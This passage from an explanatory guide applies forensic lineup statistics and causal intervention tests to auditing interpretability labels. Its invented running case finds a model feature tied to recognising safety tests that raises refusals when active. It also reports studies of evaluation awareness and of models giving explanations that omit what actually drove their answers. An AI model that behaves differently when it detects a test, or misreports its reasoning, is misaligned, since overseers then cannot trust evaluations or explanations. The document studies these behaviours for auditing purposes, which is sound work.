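*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence* reports two experiments that compared the ordinary forensic procedure with a lineup. In the first, 347 undergraduates watched a short training video and then judged eight fingerprint cases each. The suspect's print matched the crime-scene print in four cases. The researchers randomly assigned some students to compare the crime-scene print with the suspect's print alone. The others saw the suspect's print among three fillers, all close non-matches from a fingerprint database, and learned of their mistake whenever they picked a filler. The second experiment repeated the first with 105 forensic-science students, just over half of whom had some training in fingerprint analysis.

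| Suspect's print | Answer | Undergraduates, one print | Undergraduates, four prints | Forensic students, one print | Forensic students, four prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Suspect (correct) | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matches | Filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| Matches | No match | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Doesn't match | Suspect (false match) | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
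| Doesn't match | Filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Doesn't match | No match (correct) | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Among the undergraduates, fillers cut false matches to the suspect by 63% but also cut correct matches by 43%. Both fell because the students matched the crime-scene print to a filler instead. They weren't being more careful, since they answered "no match" less often with fillers than without.

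The extra prints gave students more chances to make a false match. If each judgment is independent, a student who wrongly matches a single print 35.7% of the time will correctly reject four such prints only about 17% of the time (0.643⁴). The actual rate was 26.7%, which is higher than this estimate but far below the 64.3% for a single print.

"No match" therefore became a less informative answer. With one print, undergraduates gave it 1.99 times as often when the suspect's print didn't match as when it did. With four prints, that ratio fell to 1.29, and choosing a filler was slightly better evidence of a nonmatch, with a ratio of 1.47.

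These students had little or no experience and no "inconclusive" option, so professionals might do better. The closest test is *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, the 2020 study of 43 experienced examiners. They compared crime-scene marks with either one suspect's print or an array, and the true match was sometimes missing. With arrays, they made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. Errors were rare under both procedures, but the arrays occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The experts evidently handled the harder task by declining to decide, while the students, who couldn't decline, often picked a filler. Both groups missed true matches that they would have found with a single print.

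An audit team should likewise expect its examiner to sometimes answer "none" or pick a filler even when the suspected explanation is true, so the team shouldn't treat either answer as a refutation. This is one reason the team in the invented case set a separate, much lower threshold for dropping the label.

### How likely a chosen explanation is to be right

The error rates in the table start from the truth and give the chance of each answer. A reader of an audit has the answer and wants the chance that it is true. The *positive predictive value* is the share of suspect matches that are correct, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of "no match" answers that are correct. Both depend on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the suspect's print really matches:

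positive predictive value = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the rate of correct matches when the print matches, and f is the rate of false matches when it doesn't.

Suppose examiners who perform like the undergraduates handle 10,000 cases, and the suspect's print truly matches in 1,000 of them. With fillers, they report 385 correct matches (38.5% of 1,000) and 1,188 false ones (13.2% of 9,000), so a reported match is correct about 24% of the time. Without fillers, they report 677 correct matches and 3,213 false ones, so a reported match is correct about 17% of the time.

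| Answer | Base rate | Right with one print | Right with four prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect matches | 50% | 65% | 74% |
| Suspect matches | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| No match | 50% | 67% | 56% |
| No match | 10% | 95% | 92% |

The last row looks impressive only because 90% of the suspects' prints don't match in the first place. With fillers, a "no match" answer raises the probability that a suspect's print doesn't match from 90% to only 92%.

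The forensic-science students' results follow the same pattern for suspect matches. At a 50% base rate, their matches were right 82% of the time with fillers and 69% without. The accuracy of their "no match" answers fell less, from 68% to 65%.

The base rate affects the reliability of a match more than fillers do. At a 10% base rate, adding fillers raises the probability that a matched label is correct from 17% to 24%. Raising the base rate to 50% while keeping the fillers increases it to 74%. This is the reason to require evidence-based suspicion before running a lineup. If a team screens thousands of labels on a hunch, many of the labels its lineups support will be wrong, even if the same examiner works well on labels with good prior evidence.

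A low false-match rate doesn't guarantee a high chance that a match is right. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* calls the mistake of assuming it does the "false positive fallacy". An examiner with a false-match rate of 13.2% doesn't have an 86.8% chance of being right about each match, as the 24% above shows. According to the paper, the danger is greatest when investigators find a suspect by searching a database or testing a whole population, because they then have little other reason to suspect that person.

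Nobody knows the base rate in real casework, but it is possible to estimate it from the pattern of answers. If the examiners' rates are known from tests, and S is the share of all cases in which they choose the suspect, then

b = (S − f) / (h − f)

For example, if examiners who perform like the undergraduates choose the suspect in 18% of lineups, the base rate is about (0.18 − 0.132) / (0.385 − 0.132), or 19%. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* describes a more elaborate method for eyewitness lineups. Researchers fitted a signal-detection model to the numbers of suspect choices, filler choices and rejections at different levels of confidence. They first tested it on laboratory data, without information about which lineups contained the culprit, and it correctly estimated that half did. An audit team could use either method, but the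 simple formula is unreliable if f is a guess, and the elaborate one depends on assumptions about how examiners decide.

### Absorbing errors or judging better

Fillers can make a match to the suspected explanation more trustworthy without making the examiner any better at recognising true explanations. Suppose an examiner recognises a true explanation half the time and otherwise can't tell, in which case they choose at random 40% of the time. If the examiner sees only the suspected explanation, they choose it 70% of the time when it is true (50% plus 40% of the remaining 50%) and 40% of the time when it is false. In a fair lineup of six, the suspected explanation gets only a sixth of the random choices, so these rates fall to 53% and 7%. The examiner is now eight times as likely to choose the suspected explanation when it is true as when it is false, up from 1.75 times. This works because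 the team knows which candidates are fillers and can discard any choice of one.

Psychologists call this *filler siphoning*. They disagree about whether it fully explains why lineups give better results than showups, or whether lineups also help witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

In *Why are lineups better than showups?*, Colloff and Wixted (2019) used a new procedure to separate the two explanations in three experiments with more than 3,600 people. Witnesses saw the suspect beside five similar faces but could answer only whether the suspect was the culprit, so the other faces couldn't absorb any errors. These witnesses were still better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones than those who saw the suspect alone, which means the comparison itself must have helped.

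Smith, Wells and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Fair Lineups Improve Outside Observers' Discriminability, Not Eyewitnesses' Discriminability*, which made a slightly different comparison, between lineups with good and poor fillers. Good fillers didn't improve witnesses' own judgment in a test where they had to choose someone. In a computer simulation, good fillers still made suspect identifications more trustworthy when the strength of the witness's memory was held constant. *The Impact of Fillers on Lineup Performance* tested siphoning in the same computer model and found that it could make lineups better than showups, but only in limited situations and by too little to explain the results of real experiments. Siphoning and better judgment may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

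For fingerprints, the evidence favours siphoning. The undergraduates' d', the measure of discriminability from the previous section, was about 0.8 for suspect matches both with and without fillers. The forensic-science students did slightly better with fillers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing fingerprints didn't give these students the advantage that witnesses may get from comparing faces.

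Adding fillers will prevent some of a weak examiner's errors from counting in favour of the suspected explanation, but the team shouldn't expect them to help the examiner recognise a true one. If the examiner chooses fillers in a quarter of all lineups, for instance, the team needs clearer evidence or another examiner rather than more fillers.

The 2025 paper describes an untested proposal by Guyll and Madon that would expose errors without making the task harder. A go-between gives the fingerprint examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair for which the go-between knows the answer, and the examiner doesn't know which pair is real. An audit could similarly pair each real feature with a practice feature whose meaning the case manager already knows. However, this would require a supply of such features, and it wouldn't draw errors away from the suspected explanation.

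### Estimating false matches from filler choices

In *Forensic science testing*, Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013) proposed that laboratories use fillers to estimate their error rates in real cases. If the suspect's print doesn't match, an examiner who makes a mistake should be about as likely to choose the suspect's print as any one filler. The false-match rate should then be the rate of filler choices divided by the number of fillers.

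The undergraduate experiment can be used to check this, because the researchers knew which prints matched. When the suspect's print didn't match, students chose one of the three fillers in 60.1% of cases. Dividing by three gives a predicted false-match rate of 20%, but the real rate was 13.2%. For the forensic-science students, the predicted rate was 17.7% and the real rate was 9.7%. The non-matching suspect prints probably looked less like the crime-scene prints than the fillers did. There were only eight of these suspect prints, so two or three that were easy to reject could have lowered the real rate considerably.

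In audits, the error is likely to go the other way, because examiners will often find a false suspected explanation more tempting than a filler. Dividing the filler choices equally would then make the examiner look more reliable than it is.

Yuen's *Face Matching Lineups* (2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. In the experiment, 541 students compared a still from a crime video with either one police photograph or a lineup of six. With one photograph, they wrongly matched an innocent suspect 20% of the time. When the culprit was missing from the lineup, they chose someone 59% of the time. Yuen didn't designate any of the six as the innocent suspect, so the risk to a suspect had to be estimated.

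| Assumption about the innocent suspect | Estimated false-match rate | Suspect matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| As likely to be chosen as anyone else in the lineup | 10% | 85% |
| One of the plausible members (about three on average) | 23% | 74% |
| Every member is a suspect, so any choice is a false match | 59% | 54% |
| One photograph, no lineup | 20% | 82% |

The lineup halves, slightly raises or triples the risk to an innocent suspect, depending on the assumption. Yuen considers the most favourable assumption unrealistic for video evidence, because police usually suspect someone for looking like the person in the video.

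The method has another problem in real use, which is that the team can't tell which of its lineups contain a true explanation. Examiners choose fewer fillers when one is present, so the filler rate across all lineups is too low to represent the lineups where false matches can happen. The team can avoid this by estimating a number of false matches instead of a rate:

false choices of suspected explanations ≤ filler choices / fillers per lineup

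This limit holds on average if a false suspected explanation is no more tempting than a filler, but it can be well above the actual number of false matches. In 100 of the undergraduates' lineups, half with matching suspects and half with non-matching ones, about 50 answers would be filler choices. The limit would then be about 17 false matches, but the actual number would be about 7.

In the 6,734 real police lineups described in the first section, witnesses chose a filler about 24% of the time and the suspect about 41% of the time. With five fillers per lineup, witnesses chose any given filler an average of 4.8% of the time. If innocent suspects stand out no more than fillers, this implies that at most 12% of the suspect choices were mistaken. But many of the real lineups that Steblay and Wells tested failed that condition, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

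### When nobody chooses a filler

If a team sees no filler choices in a few lineups, its true error rate may still be above zero, because the result could easily be luck. If the true filler rate is p, the chance of seeing no filler choice in n independent lineups is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n.

The human reviewer in the invented case chose no filler in 12 sets, so the upper limit is 3/12, or 25%. This shortcut slightly overstates the limit when n is small, and the exact calculation gives 22%. With no filler choices, the limit would be 5% for 60 sets and 1% for 300. If there are five equally tempting fillers and the suspected explanation is no more tempting than any of them, the team can divide these limits by five to get a limit on false matches.

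The lineups also have to be independent. Twelve lineups on one feature, read by one person, are less informative than twelve on different features with different readers, because a single misunderstanding could affect all of that one person's answers in the same way.

Hamby (2018) faced this problem when estimating the average error rate of forensic examiners. Examiners make so few mistakes that the usual statistical methods work badly, so Hamby used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible error rates and revises it as results come in. The simplest version first treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 60 lineups without an error, the average estimate is 1/62, or 1.6%, and the 95% upper limit is just under 5%. An estimate of 1.6% is more sensible than zero, but the upper limit is almost the same as the shortcut's.

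### Whether confidence predicts accuracy

Examiners are *well calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident. In the 2025 experiments, fillers made calibration worse, even though they let examiners find out about some of their mistakes.

The researchers measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. For the undergraduates' matches, it was close to zero with one print and 28 percentage points with four. Their accuracy fell from 65% to 34%, counting filler choices as wrong when the suspect's print didn't match. Their average confidence, calculated from these figures, fell only from about 66% to 62%. The students barely noticed that the task had become much harder, even though they learned of a filler error in about half of their lineups. Their calibration didn't improve over the eight cases. The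 forensic-science students were also overconfident by 28 points with fillers, and slightly underconfident without them.

A confident match to the suspect can still be more trustworthy with fillers than without. When undergraduates were 91% to 100% confident in such a match, they were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The figures for the forensic-science students were 91.7% and 66.7%, but their experiment was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance. The overconfidence figure includes filler choices, which the team can discard.

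A programming error in the experiments gave the two groups slightly different instructions for rating confidence. The researchers think this had little effect because both groups used the same 0-to-100 scale. Eight cases may also be too few to learn from, and professionals who see filler errors over several years might adjust better.

Confidence in a "no match" answer is harder to use. An examiner who says they are 90% sure no print matches may have rejected three prints easily and hesitated over the suspect's. In Yuen's experiment, high-confidence rejections were right 92.4% of the time with one photograph but only 77.7% with a lineup.

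A *rule-out procedure* recovers some of the lost information. After choosing, the examiner rates how confident they are that each remaining candidate is wrong, so the team always gets a judgment about the suspect. In Yuen's experiment, high-confidence rule-out ratings were right 86.1% of the time. Adding the ratings also helped distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, lineups scored 0.79, lineups with the ratings 0.83, and single photographs 0.85. An audit team can get these ratings with almost no extra work by asking its examiner to score all six labels after choosing one, provided this is in the plan from the start.

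### Scoring the invented audit

The language model's answers for "this text looks like a test" are now easier to interpret.

| Answer | New passages (60 sets) | Shuffled passages (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 41 (68%) | 4 (4%) |
| Any of the five fillers | 9 (15%) | 18 (18%) |
| Average per filler | 1.8 (3%) | 3.6 (4%) |
| None | 10 (17%) | 78 (78%) |

The model chose "test" about 23 times as often as the average filler, and 17 times as often as it did when the passages came from other features, so something in the passages led it to that label. The 9 filler choices are certainly errors, so the model can be wrong even when given the right passages.

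The result doesn't mean that "test" has a 68% chance of being true. All 60 sets concern the same feature, so the label is right for all of them or for none. If it is wrong, the same misleading resemblance could explain all 41 choices.

To learn how often lineups like this support a wrong label, the team needs results for many labels. It runs one lineup for each of 200 other features from the same autoencoder, using the same language model and five checked fillers per lineup, and adds an "inconclusive" option. The team already has some evidence for each suspected label. The model chooses the suspected label in 104 lineups, a filler in 30, "none" in 56 and "inconclusive" in 10.

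Nobody knows which of the 200 labels are true, so the team uses the fillers to estimate the number of false choices. It makes one estimate assuming that a false suspected label is as tempting as a filler, and another assuming that it is three times as tempting. The team set both assumptions and the confidence bands before it ran the lineups.

| Model's confidence | Suspected label chosen | Filler chosen | Estimated wrong, if as tempting as a filler | Estimated wrong, if three times as tempting |
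|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 71 | 4 | 0.8 (1%) | 2.4 (3%) |
| 50–79 | 25 | 14 | 2.8 (11%) | 8.4 (34%) |
| 0–49 | 8 | 12 | 2.4 (30%) | 7.2 (90%) |
| All | 104 | 30 | 6 (6%) | 18 (17%) |

In the top row, for example, the model chose fillers 4 times. Dividing by five gives an average of 0.8 per filler, and multiplying by three gives 2.4. The team should give little weight to the eight labels in the lowest band, where the model chose fillers more often than suspected labels. The numbers are small, so chance adds more uncertainty. Even the overall filler rate, estimated at 15%, could plausibly be from 11% to 21%.

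The factor of three is a guess, and a false label that closely resembles the truth could be far more tempting than that. To measure the correct factor, the team would need cases in which it knows that the suspected label is false, and lineups don't provide them. A later section describes how to create such cases.

The team also has to word its findings carefully, because readers may not correct for an overstatement. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* describes an experiment in which laypeople read about a fingerprint match in an invented criminal case. They gave the match more weight when the examiner claimed to believe or know that the print was the defendant's than when he or she gave a weaker conclusion that the science could justify. Cross-examination about the weaknesses of the evidence made no difference. If readers of audits react similarly, listing limitations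 later in the report won't correct the impression left by an overstated finding.

For the batch, the report may state:

> "The lineups supported 104 of 200 labels. We estimate that 6 to 18 of those are wrong, assuming that a false label is one to three times as likely as a filler to be chosen."

For the suspected explanation, it may state:

> "We gave a language model that did not know our hypothesis 60 lineups on new passages. In 41 it chose 'this text looks like a test', in 9 it chose one of five labels we had found to be false, and in 10 it chose no label. On passages from other features, it chose the 'test' label in 4 of 100 lineups."

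The team can add that a human reviewer chose "test" in 9 of 12 sets and never chose a filler. It can't yet write that the feature detects tests, because the feature may respond to dangerous requests or neat formatting instead. It also can't write that the feature makes the chat model refuse, because nobody has tested this by changing the feature's activity.

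## Testing the chosen explanation by intervention

The language model chose "test" in 41 of 60 lineups, which shows that this label fits the passages better than the five fillers do. A label that nobody listed might fit better still, and more lineups with the same fillers wouldn't reveal it. The claim about refusals also remains untested.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example about refusals to show which claims each kind of evidence can support. If a feature's activity predicts refusals, an auditor may say that the two are correlated, but not that the feature causes refusals, because something else could cause both. For example, a dangerous request might activate the feature and separately make the model refuse. If changing the feature's activity changes the refusal rate, the auditor may say that the feature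 affects refusals under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the feature is the only cause, or that it would have the same effect on new kinds of request.

### Changing the model and checking what follows

A *consequence test* checks something that must hold if the explanation is true and that played no part in choosing the explanation. When the claim is about a cause, the test usually has four steps.

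1. Write down what should change, in which direction and by how much.
2. Intervene on the model. *Ablation* removes a feature's contribution from the model's internal numbers, and *steering* adds to it.
3. Make a similar change with *matched controls*, which are other features that resemble the suspected one in everything except the claimed meaning.
4. Try a positive control, in this case a change to the model that should produce the effect.

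Matched controls are necessary because almost any large change to a model will disturb its output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared single-token features, which respond to one particular word or word fragment, with random features that were about as active at the same positions. Removing the random features did almost nothing. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even among the least active quarter, so strength of activity didn't explain the difference. For sets of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until the two removals are about the same size.

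An auditor can also check how narrow an intervention's effect is. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the targeted output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the intervention caused general damage.

### Three rates for judging a test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) begins with an example from physics, where researchers may accept a simplified description of a system if its variables predict their own future. A description that replaces every state with zero meets this standard perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors. A test of whether the description preserved measurable facts about the original system rejected it every time.

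The paper calls the first kind of test *descriptive* and the second a consequence test. It defines three rates:

null acceptance rate = null controls that the descriptive test accepts / null controls tried

positive acceptance rate = genuine candidates that the descriptive test accepts / genuine candidates tried

consequence agreement rate = accepted candidates that also pass the consequence test / accepted candidates tested

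The last rate excludes null controls. All three rates are needed because a test can achieve a perfect null acceptance rate (0%) by rejecting everything, or a perfect positive acceptance rate (100%) by accepting everything.

In the language-model case, the researchers fitted a map from the internal numbers of one Pythia model to those of a larger one, for four pairs of layers. The descriptive test accepted a map if it explained more than half the variation in the larger model's numbers on new text, or if the two sets of numbers scored above 0.5 on CKA, a common measure of similarity. For each pair, the researchers also tried five nulls, such as the real map after a random rotation, and the test accepted 12 of the 20 nulls.

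CKA compares the two sets of numbers and ignores the map between them, so rotating the map left the typical CKA score at 0.61. The share of variation explained, however, fell from 0.82 to −0.96, which is worse than always guessing the average. Collecting more text wouldn't have corrected this.

For the consequence test, the researchers changed the smaller model's activity at one position in a text and used each map to make the corresponding change in the larger model. They compared how the two models' predictions of the next word shifted. The typical correlation between the two models' shifts was 0.80 for the real maps and about zero for the nulls. The test accepted all four real maps and rejected all 20 nulls. In a repeat with protein models, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 nulls, while the consequence test again rejected every null.

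### Features that pass one test and fail the other

In the sparse-autoencoder case, the researchers trained autoencoders on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They took a feature's concept to be the next word (or word fragment) whose frequency rose most when the feature was active. The descriptive test accepted a feature if that frequency rose more than fourfold. It rejected all 16 nulls, but these were easy to reject. None showed more than a 1.2-fold rise, while the real features that some of them were built from showed rises of 137-fold or more.

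The researchers then took the 150 features in each layer with the largest rises and removed each one's contribution on new text. A feature passed if removing it hurt predictions of its concept significantly more than predictions of other words. Each feature had three controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but had different concepts. Of the 600 features, 195 dropped out, nearly all because their concept was too rare in the new text. More than half of these shared one concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article.

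Ablation had the predicted effect for 45% of the remaining 405 features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls chosen without regard to the concept. The descriptive test was informative, but most of the features it accepted did not show the predicted effect. The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after seeing a first set of results, which weakens the evidence a little, although the first version gave similar results, with 46% for the features and 7% for the controls.

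### When an intervention finds no effect

A feature can fail a consequence test because the explanation is wrong or because the test is weak. To measure their test's sensitivity, the researchers ran a positive control, in which they calculated directions that should strongly affect the prediction of each concept and removed those instead. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of them. In one layer of the larger model, it detected only 7%, and 93% of the removals had the opposite of the intended effect. The control had failed in that layer, so it couldn't show whether the test worked there.

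In the smaller model, where the control was valid, ablation supported 40% of the features. If the test misses a tenth of real effects, the true share would be about 44% (0.40 / 0.90). It could be higher, because features may have weaker effects than a direction calculated to be strong, and the test would then miss more of them.

Activating a feature where it was normally inactive supported the explanations of 65% of the 405 features, including 100 whose explanations ablation had not supported. Neither test supported the explanations of 30% of the features. The researchers hadn't planned the activation test in advance and had no matched controls for it, so the 65% is less reliable than the 45% from ablation.

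Ablation can miss a real cause because models often hold the same information in several places. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, because the model could recover the information from another word in the text. Steering avoids this problem but can push a model into a state it would never reach on its own, so an effect found only by steering shows that the feature can influence the behaviour, not that it normally does. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a score can also miss an effect entirely if it is computed at different word positions from those the ablation changes.

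### Plausible causes that failed

*Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of researchers intervening on a convincing explanation. They studied programs that design RNA molecules to fold into a given shape. Two programs written by AI models did better than the researchers' own. In cases where both the AI-written and human-written programs had met their shared target, a folding predictor that neither had used confirmed 29.3% of the designs from the AI-written programs and 9.5% of those from the human-written ones.

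The researchers looked for the cause and found that the AI-written programs' designs had far fewer "decoys", stretches of RNA that could pair with the wrong part of the molecule. Among the human-written program's designs, decoys also predicted which ones the independent predictor would confirm, even after adjusting for chemical composition. Both results were statistically significant, and the explanation made physical sense.

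The researchers then changed their own program to produce fewer decoys. Their first attempt left the number almost unchanged, so they didn't count it as a test. The second cut decoys by about 40%, but the confirmation rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%. They also tested another promising property, how strongly a molecule favoured a single fold. Moving this property 60% of the way to the AI-written programs' level made no difference on the 141 cases that could be compared directly.

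Two other conclusions were wrong before any intervention. A negative control showed that differences in chemical composition had produced false results in two versions of a statistical comparison. The AI-written programs called the main folding predictor between 4.6 and 10 times less often than the human-written program did, although their source code specified far more search, which had suggested that they simply did more computation.

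None of the seven explanations the researchers tested by intervention accounted for the advantage. Two of the interventions only partly changed the properties they targeted, so those properties could still make a small contribution. The study concerns RNA programs rather than the inside of an AI model, but its procedure suits audits well. Chen and colleagues use correlations to find candidate causes, intervene on each one, and check that the intervention changed the intended property before they look at the outcome.

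### Does an explanation use the real cause?

When a language model explains its own answer, it may draw on what produced the answer or make up a plausible reason. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes distinguishing between these possibilities by requiring a control for each encouraging result. The control removes the identity of the supposed cause and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

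The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. With the added sentence, the three main models gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of their explanations. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the expert's opinion influenced the computation that produced the explanations.

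| Evidence | Encouraging result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | 2.4 times the effect of random components on one set of questions | Random components of the same kind, with a minimum ratio of 2.0 on separate questions | The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was too small compared with its random variation |
| Copying activity from the answering stage changes the explaining stage | A change of 0.194 | Activity copied from a run in which the expert chose another option | A change of 0.189 |
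| A direction shows which option the expert chose | It explained at least 94% of the variation on new questions | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled option labels | In the model with the largest effect, this reproduced 61% to 76% of it; the limit was 50% |

Scrambling the labels provided a stricter control than using a random direction. In the model with the largest effect, the real direction clearly beat a random one with similar geometry, so an auditor who used only that comparison would have accepted the real direction. In the other two main models, removing the real direction had no detectable effect.

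A fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention had changed it about three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random control. That difference could explain the larger effect. Directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, so an auditor has to measure the edits.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments do not establish that the explanations use the expert's opinion. The models might use it through an untested route. The design also can't separate which option the expert chose from whether the expert agreed with the answer.

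### More than one true explanation

A model's behaviour can have several causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers who find one computation behind a behaviour often can't tell whether it is enough to produce the behaviour or only does so together with others. Removing two suspected causes separately and then together can help. For example, removing both might lower a model's refusal rate from 40% to 20%.

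| Removed | Refusals if both causes are needed | Refusals if either is enough | Refusals if their effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the first | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Only the second | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle case, an auditor who removed only one cause would wrongly dismiss it. Similarly, if a cause is spread over dozens of features, the auditor may have to remove them all to see any effect.

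Two explanations can also describe the same cause at different levels. For example, the human reviewer described one set of passages as requests set in an invented workplace. The invented workplace may be what makes the text look like a test, in which case the reviewer's description and the team's label are both true. A lineup that forced a choice between them would then create a false disagreement.

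Choosing an explanation is harder when conflicting ones fit equally well, because even a perfect score on a consequence test may not rule out the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. For XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, several different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and each part had more than one valid interpretation. When the researchers started with two different algorithms for XOR, both matched the network perfectly under intervention.

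Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this could matter to a regulator. Mahale looked for *circuits*, sets of connections said to produce a behaviour, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The behaviour was working out which of two people in a sentence should receive something. Mahale varied seven analytical choices, all taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour was produced and how widely it was spread. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time, and the typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

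Differences in circuit size caused part of that disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits carried some information. But an auditor who reported only one analysis would have hidden how much the findings depended on its settings. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half the planned analyses produced no circuit.

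### What a causal claim has to assume

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to list their *identification assumptions*, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false. Different explanations can fit the same evidence, and these assumptions are the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. For example, researchers who ablate a feature may be assuming that it represents one concept, that the autoencoder has captured every relevant feature, and that removing it disturbs nothing else.

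In two cases, later research undermined an unstated assumption. One study changed part of a model and got the expected behaviour, but through a route that the model might not normally use. In another study, about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which makes it harder to treat either autoencoder's features as the true set the model uses.

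Lin and Liu found no section on identification assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined. They report the same result for a survey of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so that result is weak evidence of what the full papers contain. Joshi and colleagues looked at 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts.

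Some researchers reply that weaker claims can still be useful. Joshi and colleagues describe a proposal by Neel Nanda and others to judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts or controls behaviour. For example, an engineer who can reliably reduce false refusals by adjusting one feature may not care whether another feature would work as well.

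Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is reassuring only if there is reason to expect success on others. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of text. But they accept that different uses need different levels of certainty. Steering a model may only require finding the right group of features, while editing a single fact requires isolating it.

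The disagreement is smaller than it seems. An auditor who hasn't proved that a mechanism is unique can still make a weak claim about it, but should avoid calling it "the mechanism". Even the weak claim depends on assumptions about where it will hold, and the audit should state them.

### The consequence test in the invented case

Before changing the model, the team runs its planned comparison between "test" and "dangerous information". It also adds two groups of ordinary requests to check the other rival explanations. Before counting, it decides that the "test" explanation predicts activity on at most 10% of the requests in each group.

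| Requests | Prediction if "test" is right | Requests that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests from safety tests | At least 50% | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Dangerous requests from ordinary users | At most 10% | 13 of 200 (7%) |
| Ordinary requests with neat formatting | At most 10% | 11 of 200 (6%) |
| Ordinary requests that look like short stories | At most 10% | 9 of 200 (5%) |

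These results count strongly against all three rivals but don't rule out the reviewer's description, so the team also collects 200 ordinary requests set in invented workplaces. The feature is active on 58 of them (29%). It may be active because these requests look like tests, or it may respond to the setting itself. The team keeps its label but reports this result beside it.

The next step is to test whether the feature makes the model refuse. A similar feature probably exists in real models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model examined had a direction related to being tested, and that changing the models' activity along this direction partly controlled their awareness of tests.

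The team takes 500 requests from safety tests and pairs each with a similar request from ordinary use. It predicts that removing the feature will lower the refusal rate on the safety-test requests by at least 6 percentage points more than removing a control feature. It expects removal to change almost nothing on the ordinary requests, where the feature is rarely active. Adding the feature to those ordinary requests should raise the refusal rate by at least 6 points more than adding a control feature.

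The controls are 20 features from the same autoencoder with similar activity but unrelated labels, and the team makes the edits the same size. As a positive control, the team removes a direction already known to affect refusals. A judge counts the refusals without knowing which version of the model wrote each reply.

| Change to the model | Refusals on 500 test requests | Refusals on 500 ordinary requests |
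|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (40%) | 110 (22%) |
| Suspected feature removed | 165 (33%) | 109 (22%) |
| Control feature removed (average of 20) | 198 (40%) | 110 (22%) |
| Suspected feature added | Not tested | 150 (30%) |
| Control feature added (average of 20) | Not tested | 114 (23%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 45 (9%) | 20 (4%) |

All the predictions held. Removing the feature lowered refusals on test requests by 7 points, compared with less than half a point for the average control. No control lowered them by more than 2 points. The large effect of the known refusal direction shows that the test could detect a real change.

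The feature explains only part of the difference in refusals. The model originally refused test requests 18 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, and with the feature removed, the gap is still 11 points. The remaining gap may come from other features that carry the same information or from causes unrelated to recognising a test. The team could remove groups of related features to find out, but it would need new predictions and new requests.

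The audit can now make a limited causal claim:

> "Removing this feature lowered refusals on 500 safety-test requests from 40% to 33%. Removing similar features had almost no effect. We assume that the edit did not disturb other processes that affect refusals, and that these requests are typical of the developer's safety tests."

The experiment changed the feature rather than the model's classification of the text as a test. The claim that the model refuses *because* a text looks like a test therefore also depends on the feature's label, which does not explain the feature's activity on invented workplaces.

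## Trying the audit on models whose answer is known

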